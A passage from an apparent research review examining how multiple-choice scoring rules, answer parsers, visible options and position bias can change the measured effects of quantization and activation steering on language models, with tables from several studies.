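Judges can also fill in an answer that the model never gave. Molfese and colleagues gave the larger xFinder model ambiguous replies that endorsed no option, and it still picked an option for up to 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions. In the condition with that highest rate, 68.2% of its picks were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it seems to have been solving the questions itself. If an intervention makes a model vaguer, such a judge may hide the damage by supplying correct answers that the replies no longer contain.

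### Working backwards from the options

A written answer still depends on the multiple-choice format, even with a perfect parser. A model that sees the options while it reasons can eliminate implausible ones or check each against the question. Raman and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared the answers models wrote when given only the question with the answers they gave when they saw the options before reasoning.

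On questions whose open answers a program could grade, all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when shown the answer options. The gap can't have been that large for OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, because it scored 77.34% without the options. Reasoning models worked out an answer independently and then picked the closest option on about 23% of the questions they got right only with the options, so this was not the main reason for the gap.

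To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

E = (A_options − 1/k) − A_open × (k − 1)/k

where A_options is accuracy with k options displayed and A_open is accuracy without them. Suppose a model scores 60% on open questions and 90% with four options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%, with options. The remaining 20 points are E.

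Part of that gap may come from the grader, because a fixed program had to match each open answer to the key. Raman and colleagues ran another comparison in which the model reasoned without the options and then chose a letter. They gave credit if either its open answer or its letter was correct, and corrected for what it could score by reading the options alone. Among the non-reasoning models and the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off for the second step, all but one still did better when they saw the options from the start.

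On some benchmarks, models could often pick the right answer from the options alone. With the question removed, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. Using harder wrong options did not reliably fix this. MMLU-Pro was less exploitable than MMLU for most models, but more exploitable for two Mistral models.

Raman and colleagues didn't measure an intervention, but their results show how an intervention's measured effect could mislead. Suppose training teaches a model to eliminate options, and its score on written multiple-choice answers rises from 60% to 75% while its score on the same questions without options stays at 50%. The gain is real for users who supply options, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve more problems without them.

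*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* recommends letting the model reason about the question before it sees the options, then showing the options and asking for a single letter. Multiple-choice scores obtained this way remained a good guide to how well models answered without options. The procedure works less well for models that always reason before answering, since they can start eliminating options once they see them. The conference version, published at ICML in 2026, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made.

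### What evaluators can use on frontier models

For the most capable commercial models, the choice of scoring rule is often out of the evaluator's hands. Lin and colleagues scored all nine of their models from a written letter because the providers didn't uniformly expose log-probabilities. Where an interface withholds them, the options are as follows:

| Rule | Possible without log-probabilities? |
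|---|---|
| Letter scoring | No, though the evaluator can ask the model to write a letter |
| Answer-text scoring | No |
| Target-answer scoring | Only as a rate over repeated replies |
| Generated-answer scoring | Yes |

Sampling replies gives an imprecise estimate of how often a model produces the target answer. If half of 100 sampled replies give that answer, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so detecting a small effect on one question takes many more replies.

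Even with access to probabilities, a reasoning model would be difficult to score on a single letter, because it begins its reply with reasoning. Raman and colleagues therefore excluded reasoning models from their single-letter tests, except for Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

Evaluators therefore mostly score current frontier models on generated text, so the weaknesses of parsers, length limits and visible options affect those scores. Most evidence on the size of these errors comes from weaker models. Molfese and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and the two commercial models Raman and colleagues used, o3 and GPT-4o, are no longer among the strongest.

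An outside evaluator also can't prune or quantize a model without its weights, or check a measured effect against letter or answer-text probabilities if the provider hides them. The evaluator can still compare kinds of written answer, by asking for a letter alone or for reasoning first, and by showing the options or withholding them. The Greek commonsense result changed sign between letter-only answers and answers with reasoning first, and seeing this didn't require any probabilities.

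## Is the disagreement noise, letter preference or something else?

An evaluator who has a model's weights can score the same questions under several rules, and the results may disagree about an intervention's effect. The disagreement could be chance, because every score comes from a limited number of questions. It could also come from a change in the model's preference for a letter or position, or the rules could be measuring different changes in the model. The quantization study by Abbas and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to separate these explanations.

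### Eight models at three precisions

The study covers eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters: SmolLM2 in three sizes (135M, 360M and 1.7B), Qwen2.5 in two (0.5B and 1.5B), Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Each model ran in float16 (16 bits per weight), which serves as the reference, and in two compressed forms. LLM.int8() rounds the weights and most activations to 8 bits. NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits but leaves the activations in float16.

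Every version answered the same 2,000 HaluEval questions, 1,000 ARC-Easy questions as a control, 1,000 items from BBQ (a test of social bias) and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some BBQ items are ambiguous, so their correct answer is "unknown". In the others, the passage determines the answer. Abbas and colleagues counted these as two item sets and treated TruthfulQA separately. The remaining four item sets, with eight models and two compressed forms of each model, gave 64 measured effects under each rule. They scored the answer texts by mean, sum and PMI, and the letters with the options in their released order and in reverse.

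They tested each effect with the exact McNemar test, which treats each item whose outcome changed as a coin flip. Suppose compression changes the outcome of ten items, nine from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Ten coin flips would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, with a probability of 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

With many tests, some of these probabilities will be small by luck. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 64 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about three false alarms. Holm's correction sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and applies stricter thresholds to the smaller ones. The smallest must be below 0.05/64, the next below 0.05/63, and so on. Once one fails, it and all those after it count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it also misses some real effects. Singh (2026) points out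 in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that a nonsignificant McNemar test is not evidence that a compressed model is equivalent to its original.

### One effect under four rules

The largest disagreement Abbas and colleagues highlight is the effect of 4-bit compression on SmolLM2-1.7B's HaluEval accuracy.

| Rule | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer text, mean per token | +9.8 |
| Answer text, summed | +0.8 |
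| Letter, both option orders averaged | −7.3 |
| Letter, released order only | −13.6 |

The measured effect changes by 23.4 points from the top of the table to the bottom. Switching from mean to summed scoring accounts for 9.0 of those points, although the two rules differ only in whether they divide by length, and neither uses letters. Switching from summed text to letters in both orders accounts for another 8.1, and dropping the reversed order accounts for the remaining 6.3.

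If the −7.3 is a plain average of the two orders, letter accuracy in the reversed order fell by about one point. If the model's preference had only switched from the first option to the second, accuracy would have risen in the reversed order by about as much as it fell in the released order. SmolLM2-1.7B had no such gain, so a change in position preference can't explain the whole loss.

### Ten effects under the other rules

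Ten effects on accuracy were significant under mean answer-text scoring. Abbas and colleagues retested each one under the other four rules. In this table, "rise" and "fall" mark significant effects, and a dash marks one that was not significant.

| Model | Items | Bits | Text, mean (points) | Text, summed | Text, PMI | Letter, released order | Letter, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
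| Llama-3.2-1B | HaluEval | 4 | −2.9 | – | – | fall | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | HaluEval | 4 | −8.8 | – | – | rise | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC-Easy | 4 | −3.9 | fall | fall | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HaluEval | 4 | −5.4 | – | fall | – | – |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | HaluEval | 4 | +9.8 | – | – | fall | – |
| SmolLM2-135M | ARC-Easy | 4 | −4.0 | – | – | – | – |
| SmolLM2-360M | BBQ, ambiguous | 4 | +2.7 | – | – | – | – |
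| SmolLM2-360M | HaluEval | 4 | +6.1 | – | – | rise | rise |
| SmolLM2-360M | HaluEval | 8 | +1.7 | – | – | fall | rise |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HaluEval | 4 | +3.0 | rise | – | rise | fall |

Llama-3.2-1B also loses accuracy under letter scoring, but only in the released order, where the correct HaluEval answer always comes first. A weaker preference for the first option would produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5-0.5B shows the opposite sign reversal to SmolLM2-1.7B, losing accuracy under text scoring and gaining it under letter scoring.

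All three text rules agree on only one effect, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss of 3.9 points on ARC-Easy. The model's loss on HaluEval is significant under PMI but not under summed scoring.

Two effects appear only under mean scoring: the drop for SmolLM2-135M on ARC-Easy and the gain for SmolLM2-360M on ambiguous BBQ items. Letter scoring could hardly have confirmed the ARC-Easy drop, because SmolLM2-135M's letter accuracy there was already at chance in float16.

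At 4 bits, SmolLM2-360M's letter accuracy on HaluEval rises in both option orders, so the gain doesn't look like a shift between positions. Yet it doesn't appear under either of the other text rules. At 8 bits, the same model's letter accuracy falls in the released order and rises in the reversed one, as it would if the model's choices shifted from the first option towards the second. The results for TinyLlama-1.1B fit a shift towards the first option.

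The six HaluEval effects at 4 bits were the most consistent finding of the original evaluation, which used mean scoring. None of them is significant under both of the other text rules, and three reverse under one of the letter orders. Some of the dashes may mark real effects that the tests missed, but missed effects can't explain the rises and falls that contradict each other.

### How much could be chance

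Most of the 64 effects are close to zero, so their signs matching under two rules means little. Abbas and colleagues therefore looked first at the effects that were significant under mean text scoring or letter scoring. Ten were significant under text scoring and 14 under letter scoring, with six significant under both, for a total of 18. Ten of the 18 had the same sign under both rules, compared with the nine expected on average by chance. Of the six that were significant under both rules, three had the same sign and three had opposite signs.

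These counts are small, so the next test used the sizes of all 64 effects. Abbas and colleagues split each item set into random halves, measured the effects in each half, and correlated the two sets of results. They did this 1,000 times. The average agreement, called split-half reliability, was 0.70 for text scoring and 0.84 for letter scoring. If both rules measured the same underlying changes and differed only through unrelated noise, the correlation between them should be about

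√(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77

with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.83. The observed correlation was 0.10.

With 64 effects, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.10 would run from −0.15 to 0.34 if the effects were independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater because each model contributes eight effects, but the ceiling of 0.77 is still far above that range. The ceiling may itself be too low. If the two reliabilities describe half-sized item sets, the usual adjustment for full sets would raise it to about 0.87.

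The method finds agreement where one would expect it, between mean and summed text scoring, which correlate at 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.62. Abbas and colleagues also used a sign test to check whether items tended to improve more under one rule than under another. Mean and summed scoring differed significantly in six of the 64 comparisons, all on HaluEval, while mean text scoring and letter scoring differed significantly in 13. The nine-point gap between the two text rules for SmolLM2-1.7B is therefore part of a problem with HaluEval, whereas the disagreement between text and letter scoring is more general.

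LLM.int8() adds another source of variation because its output for one question can depend on which other questions are in the same batch. In six models tested on 500 HaluEval items, rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit choices but no more than 0.6% of the float16 choices. In two of the models, rearranging them changed more answers than compression did. In a test of three models, padding alone, which adds filler tokens to make the inputs equally long, changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit choices.

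Repeating the same arrangement gave exactly the same choices, so this is not randomness in the usual sense. When Abbas and colleagues kept the activations in float16, the choices no longer depended on the arrangement, so they concluded that rounding the activations was enough to cause the dependence. NF4 doesn't round activations, and rearranging its batches changed at most 0.4% of choices. Nine of the ten effects in the table come from NF4, including both large reversals, so this problem can't explain them.

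### How much comes from position preference

Some of the letter scores in the study measured little except position preference. On HaluEval, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in the released order and 0.5% in the reversed order because it chose the first option almost every time. TinyLlama-1.1B usually chose the second option, and scored 18.8% in the released order and 80.2% in the reversed order. Under text scoring, the two models scored 47.6% and 54.5% respectively, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

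Abbas and colleagues measured this preference by the first-position rate, the share of lettered prompts on which a model chooses the first option. They combined results from both option orders so that a preference for particular answers would not look like a preference for the first position. Compression to 4 bits changed the rate significantly in all eight models, by up to 11.0 points. The rate rose in five models and fell in three. Compression to 8 bits lowered it in three models.

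Those figures combine all the datasets, and the shifts on individual item sets were often larger. On ARC-Easy, 4-bit compression made SmolLM2-360M choose the first option 59.5 points more often. Of the 64 comparisons, 31 showed significant changes, 16 upwards and 15 downwards, so an evaluator can't assume that quantization pushes every model towards the same position.

A large shift in position preference can leave accuracy unchanged if the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions. But in TruthfulQA's single-answer test, the correct answer always comes first in the released order. Accuracy changed significantly in none of the 48 comparisons under text scoring but in 10 of the 32 under letter scoring. Changes in how often the models chose the first answer largely fit the accuracy changes under letter scoring, so position preference may explain nearly all of the disagreement on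 TruthfulQA.

Letter preference explains much less of the disagreement on HaluEval, ARC-Easy and BBQ. Abbas and colleagues rescored every item in these benchmarks in all rotations of its options. The correlation with text scoring was then 0.13, but it should have been much closer to 0.77 if the uneven positions of the correct answers had caused the disagreement. The item-by-item test still found significant differences in 14 of the 64 comparisons.

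This is good evidence against a simple effect of where the benchmark puts its correct answers, but position preference can also lower a balanced score. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-0.6B and an ARC-Easy question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The uncompressed model chose "flashlights and extra batteries" in all four rotations. The 4-bit version chose A in all four, so it was right only once. The flashlights still had the highest average probability over the rotations, 0.38 against 0.24 for the next option.

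Khan and colleagues picked that question to illustrate the problem, but they also tested two models on 1,200 items from four benchmarks, using simulated quantization and letter scoring. The table compares average accuracy across the option orders with accuracy when the researchers averaged the probabilities over four orders before choosing an answer.

| Model | Accuracy averaged over orders | Effect of 4 bits (points) | Probabilities averaged first | Effect of 4 bits (points) |
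|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% to 35.1% | −14.3 | 54.8% to 47.8% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% to 61.8% | −5.6 | 71.2% to 66.8% | −4.4 |

Both methods put every option in every position equally often, but the measured loss for the smaller model is half as large when the probabilities are averaged before scoring. At 4 bits, that model chose A 78% of the time. Abbas and colleagues seem to have averaged accuracy rather than probabilities. If so, their balanced effects still include some position preference. Repeating their comparison with averaged probabilities would be a stricter test.

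A letter preference may also explain an odd result in the other direction. Khan and colleagues found that rounding the weights to 6 bits raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one, and neither 95% interval included zero. The gains shrank to 1.1 and 0.8 points when they averaged the probabilities over four orders. Both 6-bit models also spread their answers more evenly over the letters than the originals did. Khan and colleagues suspected that the letter preference had shifted but didn't test this, and they don't claim that 6-bit weights improve a model.

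It isn't clear that rounding itself causes these shifts. Khan and colleagues measured unevenness as the share of answers that would have to change letter for all four letters to be equally common. Rounding Qwen3-0.6B's weights to 4 bits raised this share from 0.15 to 0.53. Replacing the rounding error with random noise of the same strength gave 0.15 in one run and 0.37 in another. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was higher with noise (0.19) than with rounding (0.12). Other kinds of damage to a model could therefore shift its letter preferences too.

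### Differences that remain

Letter preference can't affect text scoring, but a model can still favour a particular answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, 4-bit compression lowered SmolLM2-135M's share of "Yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while "Yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. Both before and after compression, the model could barely distinguish questions whose correct answer was "Yes" from those whose correct answer was "No". If its answers were unrelated to the correct ones, this shift alone would lower its expected accuracy from about 52% to 43%. The measured loss was 10.7 points, so the shift could account for most of it.

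Abbas and colleagues found this case while studying calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Compression had raised the model's calibration error by 0.154, the largest loss in the original evaluation. They shifted the scores to correct the change in the share of "Yes" answers, without changing how the model ranked the questions within each half of the data. After this correction, compression lowered the calibration error by 0.031.

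The two rules also use different prompts. Llama-3.2-1B answered "unknown" to 0.6% of the ambiguous BBQ items under text scoring and to 47.8% under letter scoring. Since "unknown" is the correct answer to all of these items, the model's accuracy on them could fall by at most 0.6 percentage points under text scoring, even if it fell much further under letter scoring.

Letter scoring also fails for some models on ARC-Easy. TinyLlama-1.1B and the two smaller SmolLM2 models were at chance with letters, while both Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B scored higher with letters than with text. A low correlation across all the models could therefore arise partly because each rule works for only some of them.

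The quantization study also has no condition like the one Luo and colleagues used, which lists the options and scores their text, so the remaining disagreement could come from the model seeing the options, having to produce a letter, or both.

Human labels can't settle which multiple-choice rule is right, but they helped check the automatic detectors in the safety part of the same study. Abbas and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests, and compared the detectors with a small sample of human labels. At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 points according to a corrected keyword detector, 4.2 according to WildGuard (a language model that classifies responses), and 3.6 according to the estimate based on human labels. The detectors agreed on the direction of the change in all eight models, but the lower estimate from human labels suggests that the keyword detector exaggerated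 its size.

Even that estimate, which groups responses by the automatic detectors' verdicts, depends on the assumption that people would label the same share of each group as harmful compliance at every precision. Under this assumption, harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points at 4 bits. The rise would vanish if the true rate within every group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than in float16, and there were too few human labels to rule this out. The multiple-choice results show that text and letter scoring measured different changes, but not which change better reflects a gain or loss of knowledge.

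### Larger models and other kinds of quantization

Abbas and colleagues tested no model above two billion parameters. They used two compression methods from one software library, and only one template for the lettered prompts. They say they can't tell whether the effects shrink in larger models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of text and letter scoring on larger models, so the evidence about them is indirect.

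*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias usually weakens as models grow. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, while larger models' scores generally changed much less. But adding one set of solved examples to the prompt made the bias worse even for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model.

Compression to 4 bits may disturb a 4-billion-parameter model less than it disturbs Gemma-3-1B. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests whether a model abandons its answer when a user disagrees, and compares Qwen3-4B at 4 bits and at full precision. The initial answers matched on 39 of 40 sampled items. The position effect was 7.8 points at 4 bits and 11.1 at full precision, so quantization did not cause it. However, one mismatch in 40 is compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 13%, which is higher than the 7.8%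 of HaluEval items that changed outcome for Gemma-3-1B.

Quantization often causes only small losses in large models. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), three 4-bit methods lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on RoleEval, a test of knowledge about characters, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Effects this small are easier to reverse than large ones, so the measured effect for a larger model isn't necessarily less likely to have the wrong sign, even when the measurement error is smaller.

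Small net effects can also hide many changed answers. Singh compiled 1,707 comparisons from public results for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of items that changed outcome was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different items right. Hua, Lotfi and Chen found a similar pattern in 50 quantized models (*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*). Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

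With effects this small, the sign can change even under a single scoring rule. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of math problems, the two methods differed by 0.58 points on average, although 17.7% of items had different outcomes. Chance is a much better explanation for a half-point reversal than for the 23-point spread in SmolLM2-1.7B.

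Errors in reading the answer can affect newer models at every precision. In *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), Qwen3.6 began to reason on MMLU even though the prompt asked for only the final choice, and the parser often failed to find an answer. The uncompressed model did the same, so the paper treated this as a formatting problem and left the results out of its overall quality score for Qwen. Excluding them was reasonable, but a failure that occurs at every precision can still become more or less frequent after compression.

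An effect may also change direction between a small model and a larger one. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), one 4-bit method raised the share of biased answers on BBQ by 3.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B and lowered it by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B. The measured effect also depended on the choice of score. An 8-bit method lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 0.4 points, from 43.3% to 42.9%, but lowered its share of biased answers by 15.1 points.

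## Do steering and fine-tuning change the judgement or the choice of label?

Unlike quantization, steering usually aims at a particular answer, so experimenters often measure its effect with target-answer scoring. If the experimenter built the steering vector with the target always under the same letter, the target's score may rise because the model judges the question differently or just because it is more likely to produce that letter.

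### How a letter gets into a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a steering vector from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair represents the target and the other represents the source, the answer or behaviour to move away from. The experimenter records the model's activations h at the same layer and token position for both prompts, subtracts one from the other, and averages over N pairs:

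v = (1/N) × sum of (h_target − h_source)

On a new question, the experimenter adds αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength.

The two prompts in a pair can be identical except for the answer letter at the end. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, build their multiple-choice vectors from answer letters, with the letter of the target answer on one side and the other letter on the other. Averaging removes differences that vary at random between pairs, but it keeps constant ones. Let m be the part of the difference that comes from the meaning of the target answer, and l the difference between the state after "A" and the state after "B". If these parts simply add, and the target has the letter A in a share p of the pairs, then

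v = m + (2p − 1) × l

The difference between the answer letters cancels out of the steering vector if the target is A in half the examples. If the target is always A, the vector contains the whole difference, and if it is A in 80% of examples, the vector contains 60% of the difference.

A steering vector can include a preference for a letter even if no prompt ends with one. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. Each prompt described one such context, listed "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ended with "Answer:". They recorded the activations at that last token, just before the model would produce a letter. The difference in activations between the chef's prompt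 and the engineer's can therefore include a preference for C over A as well as a difference in judgement.

### Reassigning the letters

To separate a change in judgement from a push towards a letter, Gao and colleagues kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters on questions they had not used to build it. Suppose a vector should move the model from "taboo", originally A, to "expected", originally C. The test now lists "A. expected", "B. taboo" and "C. normal". A change in judgement should raise A relative to B, whereas a push towards the old letter should raise C relative to A. If steering changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +2, the letter effect is +3 (C relative to A) and the meaning effect is −1 (A relative to B).

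The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with separate vectors for each of the three pairs of labels. The table gives the average change in the log-probability margin of target over source, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the meaning |
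|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | +4.63 | +4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | +3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | +3.56 | +0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | +4.13 | +2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | +3.19 | +0.02 |

Both columns come from the same model runs and differ only in which letters count as target and source. In two rows, that difference reverses the sign of the effect. The 95% intervals for both negative effects exclude zero.

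The last three rows give a rough estimate of how much the letters and the meaning each contribute. In each row, two labels swap letters and the third keeps its own. The estimate assumes that the pushes on letters and on meaning add up, that each raises its target as much as it lowers its source, and that they are equally strong for all three pairs of labels. Under these assumptions, averaging over the pairs cancels the push on letters out of the meaning column and the push on meaning out of the letter column. The averages are 3.63 for letters and 0.92 for meaning. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters, so about four fifths of the original gain seems to come from the letters.

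In this test, A was always in the first row, so an apparent effect on the letter could have been an effect on the row. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a larger test that combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). They compared the effects on the meaning, the label's rank in its set (C, Z and 3 all rank third) and the row. These effects are differences between steered and unsteered runs, without the adjustment for random vectors.

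| Model | Meaning | Rank of the label | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In three of the four models, the vector has the largest effect on the label and hardly any on the row. In Qwen, it affects meaning more than the label. Much of the label effect is specific to the letters used to derive the vector. For Mistral, the effect falls from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers.

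The models' average accuracy without steering was only 47% to 51%, against 33% for guessing, so they may not know enough about social norms for a vector to change their judgement. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model answered correctly under all six assignments, the effect on the label still exceeded the effect on the meaning by 0.43, compared with 0.58 on all pairs.

One component of the steering vector, with 15.4% of its squared length, produced 96.3% of the effect on the original letters. Removing this component also reduced the effect on meaning, from 0.018 to 0.006 on a scale of probability margins, so it did not reveal an underlying change in judgement. Recording the activations earlier, at the end of the scenario and before the options, almost eliminated the letter effect but also removed most of the small effect on meaning.

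### A dataset where the order reverses

Gao and colleagues repeated the test with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds vectors to selected attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between tokens. They also ran CAA on two more datasets. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Social Chemistry 101 (SC101), it judges whether an action is bad, ok or good. The ranges below cover the five reassignments of the letters.

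| Test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NormBank, CAA | +3.00 to +4.13 | −0.97 to +2.18 |
| NormBank, ITI | +6.26 to +7.34 | −3.05 to +1.71 |
| MNLI, CAA | +1.27 to +3.06 | −0.47 to +2.53 |
| SC101, CAA (in probability) | −0.02 to +0.10 | +0.07 to +0.20 |

ITI, a different method, gives the same result, though only for three models. Gao and colleagues left out Llama because ITI did not raise its target score even with the original letters. On MNLI the letter effect is larger on average, but Qwen is again the exception. Averaged over the reassignments, Qwen's meaning effect was larger than its letter effect by 1.97, while in Gemma, Mistral and Llama the letter effect was larger by 3.09, 2.65 and 1.27. Qwen was also generally the most accurate of the four on MNLI before steering. That fits the idea that a vector can carry a judgement only if the model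 makes one, but Gemma was fairly accurate too and had the strongest letter effect.

On SC101 the effect on meaning is larger than the effect on the letter under all five reassignments. This doesn't show that moral judgements about actions are easier to steer than judgements about context, because the difference from NormBank could come from the layer as much as from the dataset. The SC101 vectors came from layers that Gao and colleagues had chosen earlier, mostly nearer the middle of the network than the NormBank ones. When they tested NormBank at different depths, the effect on meaning was larger by 0.06 in probability at 50% depth, but the effect on the letter was larger by 0.24 at 75% depth. The steering strength and the way of pairing examples also differed between the datasets, and Gao and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause.

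### A higher target score without better judgement

Gao and colleagues also built a balanced vector by averaging the vectors from all six assignments of letters to answers and scaling the result to the original vector's length. Each answer has each letter equally often across the six assignments, so the effect of the letter cancels out. With the balanced vector, the effect on meaning became larger than the effect on the label in Llama and Gemma, and nearly equal to it in Mistral.

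The scoring rule determines whether this repair looks like an improvement. The repair lowers the gain in the target margin from 4.62 to 1.26 when answers are scored by letter under the original assignment, but raises it from 2.85 to 3.91 when they are scored by the label words ("taboo", "normal", "expected"). A researcher who tested only with the original letters would have kept the vector that depends more on those letters.

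Scoring the words doesn't prove a change in judgement either. As a control, Gao and colleagues built a vector from prompts that contained a label word but no scenario. This vector can't encode a judgement about any situation, yet it raised the target word's margin by 2.62.

A stricter test compares the paired contexts. Whatever its general leaning, the model should favour "expected" over "taboo" more strongly for the chef than for the engineer. Steering that pushes both contexts equally towards "expected" raises the target score without changing this comparison. With the original letters, the models ranked 1.5 percentage points fewer pairs correctly on average with the CAA vectors than with random vectors. Llama gained 0.75 points, while the other three models lost between 1.3 and 3.0. With label words, the average drop was 0.6 points. So the target score rose a great deal while the models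 became slightly worse at telling the contexts apart, much as a target's probability can rise while accuracy falls. To show that a model now judges norms differently, steering would have to change how it distinguishes between contexts, and it is perhaps unsurprising that adding the same vector to every prompt doesn't improve this.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control for a target score because they contain nothing related to the task. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares how vectors built for two competing targets affect the same target's score. In an invented example, the vector for one ethical framework raises that framework's score by 0.20, and the vector for a rival framework raises the same score by 0.18. Only 0.02 is then specific to the target, and the other 0.18 is a general effect that a random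 vector would not reproduce. If one vector is stronger than the other, the comparison is biased in opposite directions for the two targets, so the paper reports the average over both.

### Multiple choice against written replies

Gao and colleagues also rebuilt three published CAA vectors, for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), and applied them to two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each vector by the margin between the answer letters, and then by how strongly written replies to open questions showed the behaviour. Three language models rated the replies from 0 to 10, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180 replies.

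| Behaviour | Model | Letter margin (95% interval) | Written replies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
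| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

The refusal vector appears to have a large effect on multiple-choice answers but has no detectable effect on written replies. For sycophancy, the multiple-choice and written effects have opposite signs in both models, but in neither model are both effects clearly different from zero. In the 13B model, the fall in the letter margin is reliable and the rise in written sycophancy is uncertain. In the 7B model, the fall is uncertain and the rise is reliable. These results suggest a sign reversal but don't quite establish one.

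When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the multiple-choice effects for hallucination and refusal stayed at 94% to 110% of their original size, so these vectors moved the model towards the meaning of the answer rather than a particular letter. That movement didn't carry over to what the model wrote. Besides the scoring rule, the two tests also differed in their questions and steering strengths (1 for multiple choice, 2 for written replies).

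### When the correct answer is also the more probable one

Properties other than the answer's letter can also coincide with the target when a researcher builds a steering vector. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* examines one of them, the probability the model already gives to each answer. The paper calls all the texts that express an answer the answer's basin, and their total probability its mass. On most questions, a good model gives the correct answer more mass than the wrong one. A vector built to point from wrong answers to correct ones may therefore point from less probable answers to more probable ones instead.

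The steering experiment used the base model Gemma-3-4B-PT on questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The researchers built one correct-minus-wrong vector for each dataset, using only questions where the correct answer had more mass. They applied each vector to two kinds of new questions and measured the change in each answer's mean log-probability per token.

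On both datasets, steering favoured whichever answer started with more probability mass, raising its score by more than the other answer's. It therefore favoured the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The vector, strengths and scoring rule were the same throughout, so only the questions can account for this difference.

The measured effect therefore depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose a vector changes the margin of the correct answer by +0.3 where that answer is ahead and by −0.3 where it is behind. On a benchmark where the model starts with 80% of the answers right, the average margin rises by 0.18. On a harder one where it starts with 30%, the average falls by 0.12. Target-answer scoring therefore shows a benefit on the first benchmark and harm on the second. Accuracy stays at 80% and 30%, because the vector only widens existing leads and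 never changes which answer is ahead.

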